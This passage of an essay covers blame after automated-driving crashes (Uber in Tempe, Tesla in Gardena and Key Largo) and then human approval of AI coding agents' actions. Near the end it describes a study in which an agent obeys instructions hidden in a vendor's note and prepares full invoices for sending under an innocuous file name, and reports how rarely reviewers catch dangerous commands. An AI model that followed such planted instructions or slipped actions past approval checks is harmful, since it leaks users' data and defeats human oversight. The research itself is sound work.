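Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the street, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software could recognize pedestrians, but its designers had not accounted for people who cross in the middle of a block. The software also discarded its record of an object's movements each time it reclassified the object. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

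Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the second was up, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

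Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her path with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research center, re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

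### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip, although Uber banned operators from using phones. She looked down toward the phone for about 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it then.

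The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. According to a critique on the website Visual Expert, this contradicts the NTSB's own account of how badly people supervise automation. The objection has some merit, since supervisors in the Leeds simulator reacted up to a second later than people driving by hand.

A fairly slow supervisor could probably have saved Herzberg. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact when the road straightened, and at about 44 mph it needed roughly 70 feet to stop. That left about 2.6 seconds to react. The NTSB gave a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, but it seems to have ignored that a car covers less ground while braking. An operator who took 2.72 seconds, the average in published takeover studies, would probably have hit her at less than 20 mph, if at all.

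*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, though the expectation would be unreasonable if her job had been to wait for the alarm, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had also completed three weeks of training in a program that used motorized dummies to simulate jaywalking pedestrians. She had the time, skill and means to prevent the crash, and could have gotten the information she needed by looking up.

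### What Uber left to one person

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, because a new tablet had made taking notes easier and having one operator per car let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would probably have deterred the operator from streaming a television show for 39 minutes.

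Uber could also have caught Vasquez by checking her videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and fired the other nine. It usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so it probably missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, had never received a reprimand, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

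The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The Uber unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

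The NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. That may explain why using the phone seemed safe to her, but starting a television show is a decision, unlike letting one's mind wander. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also described Uber as complacent. He thought its managers had removed the second person because everything was going well.

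### How blame moved from the victim to the operator

Herzberg was the first person blamed in public. Jenkins (2018) reports that on the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was likely not at fault. She thought the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode" because Herzberg "came from the shadows". If that had been true, it would largely have cleared Vasquez as well, though Moir acknowledged that prosecutors might charge Vasquez. Phoenix New Times later criticized Moir for giving her opinion when her department had only just begun investigating.

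Moir was relying on video from the car, which made the street look much darker than it was. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car toward the scene at night while a colleague in dark clothes stood with a bicycle near where Herzberg had been. The officer could see the colleague when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. Police also discovered the streaming and called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

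The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, had previously worked with Uber, so it asked another county to decide on charges. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Because Uber was no longer a suspect, she considered the conflict of interest resolved and sent the case back to Maricopa County, which then decided whether to charge the former Uber employee who had been in the driver's seat.

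Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety advocates objected to holding the person behind the wheel accountable but not her employer or the company that designed the vehicle.

On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, the Uber's backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV, and under the plea agreement her felony could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

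Uber still faced some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### The red light in Gardena

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, and ran a red light at 74 mph. It hit a Honda Civic and killed the two people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer later testified that the car had not braked, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

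In October 2021, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) report that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash involving partial automation. Vasquez's case came earlier, but she had been supervising a test vehicle. Legal experts saw the charges against Riad as a warning to people who use systems like Autopilot, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

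Riad first pleaded not guilty, then no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison but received two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the restitution decision came on the day of Tesla's Autopilot recall.

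Donald Slavik, a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, told reporters that the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it restricted Autopilot to controlled-access highways. The recall did not impose that restriction, but his point about Tesla's part in the crash is still fair, because Autopilot was on when the car reached a local street with traffic lights.

The families of both victims sued Riad and Tesla. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* reports that Tesla settled litigation over the crash for an undisclosed sum in 2025, a few weeks after it lost the Key Largo case.

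### An employee and a customer

Vasquez was doing her job, while Riad was using a product anyone could buy. (Fortune describes him as a limousine service driver but doesn't say whether he was working that night or owned the Tesla.) In one respect, this makes Vasquez more blameworthy, because Uber had trained her, paid her to watch the road and told her not to use a phone, whereas Tesla drivers mostly get a manual and some on-screen messages. Participants in Zhai, Gao and colleagues' study also held a professional test driver to a higher standard.

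Vasquez had less control over her situation than Riad did. Uber chose the route, the software and the number of people in the car, and she could not do her job with the automation off for the whole shift, whereas Riad could have driven the car himself. Uber also had more power over Vasquez than Tesla had over Riad, because it could watch her on video, discipline her or assign her a partner.

In a civil case, vicarious liability would usually make Uber automatically liable for Vasquez's carelessness at work. Tesla was not Riad's employer, so the victims' families would have had to show that Tesla itself had done something wrong or sold a defective product. Criminal law mostly does not hold employers automatically responsible for their employees' serious crimes. Vasquez's employment therefore gave Herzberg's family a stronger claim against Uber but did not give Vasquez much protection from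 prosecution.

Neither Vasquez nor Riad went to prison. Vasquez pleaded to a lesser offense, while Riad was convicted of manslaughter. Little can be inferred from this difference, because the cases involved different state laws, different numbers of deaths and negotiated pleas.

### How many other drivers have prosecutors charged?

Marquette University Law School's article lists only two known criminal prosecutions for crashes that resulted from misuse of an automated driving system: Riad's and the manslaughter case over the crash in Katy. That count is too low. It leaves out Vasquez, perhaps because she was testing a prototype, and the Ford driver in Philadelphia whom prosecutors charged with DUI homicide, perhaps because the main allegation was drunk driving.

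In 2020 a Japanese court convicted a Tesla driver whose car killed a motorcyclist in 2018 after he dozed off with Autopilot on. In 2018 a British court banned a man from driving for 18 months because he had moved to the passenger seat while his Tesla drove along a motorway, although nobody was hurt. Prosecutors may also charge drivers with ordinary reckless driving without drawing attention to the automation, so the true number of cases involving automation is probably higher.

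Prosecutions seem rare compared with the number of fatal crashes. One reason is that the crash often kills the driver, as it did Joshua Brown, Walter Huang and Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. Another is that prosecutors don't always bring serious charges when the driver survives. George McGee, for example, got only a $1,000 fine.

Most of the drivers whom US prosecutors charged had done something flagrant, or had allegedly done so. Vasquez was watching television, the driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, and the driver in Katy had pressed the accelerator to the floor. Riad ran a red light at 74 mph, which would be serious in any car. These cases therefore provide little evidence that prosecutors charge people whose minds merely wander, who best fit the description of moral crumple zones.

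### Why companies rarely face charges

Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber, so any explanation of her decision is partly a guess. Lack of intent, the obvious explanation, does not distinguish Uber from Vasquez, because nobody thought either wanted to hurt anyone. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires only criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk when that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care.

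Even that is hard to prove against a company. Uber had a respectable reason for each of its decisions. Engineers delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and switched off Volvo's system because the radars interfered with each other. Managers removed the second person because the tablet had simplified the work. The decisions were dangerous in combination, and each group could assume that the operator would catch whatever its own part of the system missed. This is the problem of many hands, which Kroll and colleagues also see in the development of AI.

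To charge a company, a prosecutor must usually find a crime that counts as the company's own. US federal courts can attribute a crime to a company if any employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For serious crimes, many states require that a senior manager took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Prosecutors normally can't combine several people's minor carelessness into one serious crime.

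Prosecutors also have practical reasons to charge the driver rather than the company. They had video of Vasquez looking away from the road, but to build a case against Uber, they would have had to reconstruct months of engineering and staffing decisions. Uber could also have pointed to its ban on phones and argued that Vasquez's disobedience caused the crash. Because a company can't go to prison, prosecutors may prefer to leave it to regulators and civil courts.

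Prosecutors do sometimes charge companies. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. The Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France over the crash of Flight 447, which left no surviving crew member for prosecutors to charge instead.

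### A crumple zone or ordinary criminal law?

If a delivery driver in an ordinary van watched television at the wheel and killed a pedestrian, prosecutors would charge the driver and probably not the delivery company, even if its managers rarely checked on their drivers. By that comparison, Vasquez's treatment was normal. Kroll and colleagues call her a moral crumple zone and argue that the footage revealed gaps in her capacity to control the car. But the footage also shows her repeatedly looking toward her phone, which she could have put away.

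The comparison with the van leaves out an important difference, that Vasquez wasn't steering. If a human driver had tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without braking, prosecutors would have wanted to charge that driver first. In Tempe, software did this, and its behavior resulted from choices by many people, none of whom was an obvious defendant. Criminal law has always been better at punishing individuals than organizations. This matters more with automation, which moves driving decisions from a person in the car to an organization.

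Criminal law also protects supervisors by requiring a gross failure for criminal negligence. If Vasquez had been watching the road and braked half a second too late, prosecutors would have struggled to show such negligence. This requirement should protect many of the people Elish worries about most from conviction, though not from an investigation or bad publicity.

Vasquez deserved some blame, and prosecutors had good reason to charge her. The better objection is that nobody had to answer in criminal court for Uber's decisions, which had made her the last safeguard. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard evidence about those decisions. Riad's plea likewise meant that no criminal jury considered why Autopilot was available on a street with traffic lights.

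## How a jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash

In the summer of 2025, a civil jury in Miami heard the case over George McGee's crash in Key Largo, Florida, and had to divide the fault between McGee and Tesla by percentage. The jury considered why Autopilot was available on a road it wasn't meant for.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, McGee was driving his Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. A few miles from home, he was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. On the far side of the intersection, Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked a Chevrolet Tahoe off the road to look at the stars and were standing next to it.

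Autopilot was on, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's 45 mph cap. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the intersection at about 62 mph and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo. Benavides Leon died. Angulo survived with chronic pain, post-traumatic stress disorder and some cognitive impairment.

McGee told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He admitted, according to the pretrial order of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. At 62 mph, a car covers 1,000 feet in 11 seconds and can stop in about 180 feet if it brakes hard (at 0.7 g).

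The driver's foot on the accelerator became a central issue at trial. Pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control's speed cap and braking, but Autopilot kept steering. The car displayed a message about the braking 66 seconds before the crash. The sides disagreed about whether the pedal also disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate system.

Even if McGee had lifted his foot, the car probably would still have crashed. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs at the time, and Tesla says its emergency braking reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. But a car has nearly twice the energy at 62 mph as at 45, so his speed made the crash much more violent.

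The car's computer detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away, and gave only a visual alert. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. According to the court's timeline, all but the last came more than a minute before the crash.

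### What McGee expected Autopilot to do

McGee testified that he bought the car because he thought its driver-assistance package would help with his long commute. He had probably watched videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He did not think Elon Musk's claims had influenced his decision.

The driver expected Autopilot to keep him in his lane and to stop for a parked car, and after the crash he believed the emergency braking and collision warning had malfunctioned. But he knew the car did not stop for stop signs. Tesla pointed out that he had stopped at this one dozens of times, always by pressing the brake himself.

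A driver can know that his car ignores stop signs and still expect it not to hit a parked vehicle. McGee had a reason to blame the car after the crash, but he also made damaging admissions about himself, which makes his account more believable. Even if true, it only partly excuses him, because he knew he was approaching a stop sign that the car would not obey.

### What each side argued at trial

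The victims' lawyers did not deny that McGee had been careless. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but Florida juries can assign a share of the fault to someone who isn't on trial. Tesla wanted that share to be 100%. As the trial began, it said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology", according to Fortune (2025).

The victims argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately and that the car had three design defects.

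| Alleged defect | The victims' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Tesla could have blocked it on Card Sound Road | Over 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only the hands-free Cadillac CT6 had such a restriction |
| The car checked attention poorly | It sensed hands on the wheel, not where the driver was looking | Only four cars then had cameras that watched the driver |
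| The car neither braked nor sounded an alarm | Its computer had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | Those detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not control the car |

Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made. This rule helps Tesla most on emergency braking, because of its tests of other 2019 cars. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused more false alarms, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason can be hit from behind.

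Tesla's comparison with other manufacturers is weaker on the question of where drivers could use Autosteer. If nearly every company leaves out a safeguard, they may all be making the same mistake, and the Cadillac shows that a restriction was possible. Tesla replied that Cadillac's system relied on maps, while Autopilot followed lane markings and left the driver to judge the conditions. That explains the different design, but not why Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on some roads against the instructions in its own manual.

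The evidence about McGee's hands helped both sides. The car sensed them on the wheel for the 20 seconds before the crash, and Tesla took this as proof that he was in control. But he was feeling around for a phone during some of that time, so sensing his hands revealed little about his attention. A camera might have done better, though in the San Antonio crash Ford's camera system classed a distracted driver as attentive.

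The jurors also heard about the crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Tesla complained that this evidence made the trial about a cover-up. According to Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the data issue was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective.

Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. She was not in the jury room, so this is a guess. If she is right, the award was not simply a judgment on Autopilot's design. Tesla attached a transcript of the podcast to its motion.

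### Dividing the damages

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

Under comparative fault, Tesla owes only its own percentage of each amount.

| | Compensation set by the jury | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
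| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $242.6 million. Early reports, such as one in Law360, gave the verdict as $329 million, which included McGee's share of the compensation.

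The victims can't collect McGee's $86.4 million share of the damages from Tesla. Few drivers have close to that much money or insurance, and the amount of his settlement is not public. Some states make each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss in at least some cases, so that an injured bystander is still compensated if one of them can't pay. Florida mostly doesn't, so the jury's decision to put most of the fault on the driver greatly reduced what the victims could recover.

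Tesla's part of the $329 million, a total that includes McGee's share, is about 74%, more than twice its share of the fault. The difference is due to punitive damages, which depend on how badly a defendant behaved. The law firm WSHB describes Florida's threshold for them as close to criminal recklessness. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee but could award punitive damages only against Tesla, because McGee was not on trial.

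The victims had asked for $345 million, including $109 million in compensation. Tesla argued that the jurors must have acted out of emotion, because they set the compensation $20 million higher than the victims' lawyers had requested. Before the verdict, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

### If the injured person had been the driver

Suppose that McGee had been the only person hurt, that his damages were $10 million, and that he had sued Tesla and the jury had divided the fault in the same way. The amount he received would have depended on the state.

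In states with "pure" comparative fault, such as California and New York, the court would subtract his 67% and award him $3.3 million. In most states, however, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame gets nothing, and in some of these, neither does a plaintiff who is exactly half to blame. A few states, including Alabama and Virginia, traditionally bar plaintiffs who are even slightly at fault, although some of them treat claims over defective products differently.

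The table compares what Tesla would have to pay under each rule.

| Rule | Driver 67% at fault sues | Driver 45% at fault sues | Bystander sues, with the driver 67% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $3.3 million | $5.5 million | At least $3.3 million |
| Cutoff at about half | Nothing | $5.5 million | At least $3.3 million |
| Any fault bars the claim | Nothing | Nothing | At least $3.3 million |

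Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so no cutoff could apply to them. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that this made their case unusual, because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If a jury had divided the fault the same way in those crashes, the drivers' families would have received nothing in most states. Florida adopted a cutoff in 2023, so a driver found 67% at fault for a crash there today would also get nothing.

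The cutoff is defensible, because someone who is mostly to blame for her own injury has a weak claim on other people's money, and a driver who risks her own life wrongs nobody else. But it also means that a manufacturer can pay nothing even when a jury finds it one-third responsible for a customer's death. The driver's family then bears the whole loss, which is close to what Elish describes, even if the jurors divided the fault sensibly.

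It also weakens the financial incentive to make the car safer for its own driver. A manufacturer that expects juries to put most of the fault on drivers expects to pay less in damages when a crash hurts only the driver, although it still has to consider its reputation and regulators.

A real jury might divide the fault differently if the driver were the victim. Jurors might feel sorrier for her, or assign her a little less than half the fault if they knew about the cutoff. Under that rule, lowering her share from 51% to 49% would raise her recovery on a $10 million claim from nothing to $5.1 million. Lawyers for both sides would therefore argue hardest over those few points, which jurors cannot measure precisely.

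### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

On August 29, 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that, even if he wasn't, his share of the fault should be much closer to 100%. It also objected to the evidence about the data, Musk's statements and other crashes. Bloom refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports.

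Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia. On July 9 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least limit them to three times the "net" compensatory damages. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that Bloom failed to apply a limit in Florida law.

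The size of the limit depends on the word "net". A limit of three times Tesla's $42.6 million share would be $127.7 million, which would reduce the total it owes to $170.3 million. A limit of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would not reduce the award.

A limit based on the net figure would also tie Tesla's punishment to McGee's carelessness. If the jury had moved one percentage point of fault from Tesla to McGee, the compensation Tesla owed would have fallen by $1.29 million and the limit on its punitive damages by another $3.87 million. McGee's carelessness did not change what Tesla knew about its drivers or what it did about them, although one can argue that such a limit keeps the punishment in proportion to the harm for which Tesla is responsible.

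Tesla wants larger cuts than the states propose as a fallback. It argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of Tesla's share of the compensation, which would bring the total to about $85 million. It also considers the compensation excessive and wants it reduced to $69 million before it is divided by fault. With both cuts, Tesla would owe about $46 million. This is the only outcome described here with punitive damages in which Tesla would pay less than the $60 million settlement it refused.

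Tesla's best argument against any punitive damages probably rests on *Tesla v. Banner*, the Florida appeals decision that Bloom declined to follow. In it, Judge Kuntz (2025) held that the estate of Jeremy Banner, a driver, had not shown the level of negligence that such damages require. A truck had allegedly driven through a stop sign before Banner's crash. Federal courts must apply Florida law as Florida's courts do, so much may depend on whether the Eleventh Circuit agrees with Bloom that the evidence against Tesla was stronger in McGee's case.

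The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A ruling on punitive damages alone would not change the division of fault. But if the judges accept that McGee was the sole cause, his share of the fault would in effect rise from 67% to 100%, and the victims would get nothing from Tesla.

### How much one verdict can show

Tesla won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In Los Angeles, a jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, a driver whose car had swerved into a curb. In Riverside County, jurors sided with Tesla in a suit over the death of Micah Lee, although two of the plaintiffs were his passengers. Even an innocent victim can therefore win only if the jury finds that a defect helped cause the crash.

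Since the Key Largo verdict, Tesla has settled several cases that might have led to another verdict. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reports that Tesla settled the Mendoza case right before a jury could hear it. The verdict may have made Tesla warier of juries, but companies often settle to avoid bad publicity or the cost of a trial, and confidential settlements don't reveal how anyone would have divided the fault.

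Cases that reach a verdict are therefore an unusual sample, and this case was unusual even among those. The victims were bystanders, the driver had a long record of strikeouts, and an outside researcher had recovered the missing crash data. Other victims may not have such strong evidence.

The 33% is also hard to interpret. Tesla says the verdict does not show which of the victims' theories the jury accepted. The jurors may have thought that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off the road, watched McGee more closely, made the car brake or warned him better. A manufacturer trying to avoid the same result would not know which change mattered most.

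The jury heard the victims' best evidence against Autopilot and still gave McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla, which people who blame the driver can cite in their favor. People who worry about moral crumple zones can reply that Tesla got a share only because the victims found strong evidence and the case reached a jury. Cummings told Bloomberg that Tesla had been able to dodge responsibility "because the driver was the scapegoat". She was a paid witness for the victims, but she could still be right about earlier cases.

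McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He had a clear view for 11 seconds, working brakes and long experience with that stop sign, and he testified that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. A large share of the fault seems fair for someone with that much control. His 67% share is therefore weak evidence that juries blame supervisors too much. Tesla's 33% is also weak evidence that juries usually hold a car's design responsible when the driver has made a mistake.

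The verdict shows that jurors can hold a driver mainly responsible and still punish the manufacturer severely. This counts against the idea that blaming the person necessarily protects the technology. A harder test would be a driver who kept her eyes on the road but whose mind had wandered. If jurors gave her a much smaller share of the fault than McGee, they would be allowing for her limited control, which participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment did not do for Robyn.

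## User responsibility terms and approval prompts in AI agents

George McGee could have seen the stop sign by looking up. The user of an AI agent usually sees only what the agent's software shows her, which may be one line of code and a button to approve it. Like McGee, she supervises a machine that is usually right, under instructions written by its maker.

Most of the evidence about such users comes from coding agents, which write, change and run software. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions sampled in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic has also published detailed data on its coding agent, Claude Code.

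### What Anthropic asks of its users

On a security help page, Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." It adds that the agent has only the permissions they grant it. Tesla takes much the same position on Autopilot.

Anthropic also advertises that users don't have to watch Claude Code work. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. With the default prompts, Anthropic wrote, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away." By August 2026, it was promoting auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours. The customers cited in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) include Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company whose research agents work overnight.

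Anthropic warns in *Permission modes*, its current guide to permission settings, that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The company tells users not to treat the mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

Anthropic's message to users is more consistent than Tesla's message to drivers. Tesla's advertising makes Autopilot sound relaxing, but drivers have to watch the road the whole time. Anthropic does mean that users can walk away from ordinary tasks. But the agent chooses the steps, so a user may start what looks like an ordinary task, such as tidying up old files, without knowing that it will involve a sensitive operation an hour later.

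The sentence about responsibility is also a better fit for the older way of working, because a user can't review a command before approving it when a second model approves it instead. If that model lets a harmful command through, the user may still be to blame for choosing the setting or the task, but not for approving a command she never saw.

### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a login page, with the agent in Manual mode, where she approves most actions herself. The agent can read her files without asking. Then it wants to run a command that installs some additional software, and several things happen in order:

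1. The software checks whether she has written a rule forbidding this kind of command. If she has, it blocks the command.
2. It checks which mode she is using, because some modes approve certain actions automatically.
3. It checks whether she has already approved this kind of command. If so, the command runs and she sees no question.
4. Otherwise the agent stops and shows her the command. She can approve it, approve it and ask not to see the question again, or refuse.

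The agent waits until she answers. If it wants to edit a file rather than run a command, she sees the proposed changes instead.

In documentation from mid-2025, Anthropic wrote that choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) applied permanently to that command in that project. For file edits, it lasted until the end of the session. More recently, the prompt for a shell command often includes another choice, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which lets a programmer who is tired of answering prompts turn most of them off.

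Claude Code has six modes, which differ in how much they ask of the user.

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user decides on most edits, commands and uses of the network |
| Accept edits | Edits and simple file commands in the project folder go ahead, and the user decides on most other actions |
| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it |
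| Auto | A second AI model approves or blocks most actions that carry some risk |
| Don't ask | The software refuses anything that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead, unless the user has written a rule against it |

New Claude Code users started in Manual mode until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Auto mode is now the default for ordinary sessions on every plan. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has comparable modes called Auto-review and Full Access.

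### How often users say yes

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published around the time auto mode was introduced. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect supervisor could approve 99.95% of prompts. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they think harder about plans. But plans also give users more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, but she seldom has reason to refuse a command that runs her tests.

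Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Some of these rules approve any Python program, which amounts to approving almost anything.

In February Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

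The interruptions suggest that these users look at the work, but most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who often corrects the agent's approach could still miss a harmful command.

People who review agents' finished code also seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The agents may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable, and the study had no direct measure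 of code quality. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as an explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, though better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

### Whether users notice harmful actions

Researchers have planted harmful actions among approval prompts to measure how often people catch them, because approval rates alone don't show this. In the largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

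These testers were working in a test environment where none of their own work was at risk, and a programmer protecting her own company's data might read more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode. Still, the testers did very poorly even though they knew someone was evaluating them, and knowing that should have made them more careful.

Whether a user can catch a harmful action depends heavily on what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions that someone hid in a vendor's note and copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable,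 so a careful user could easily approve.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
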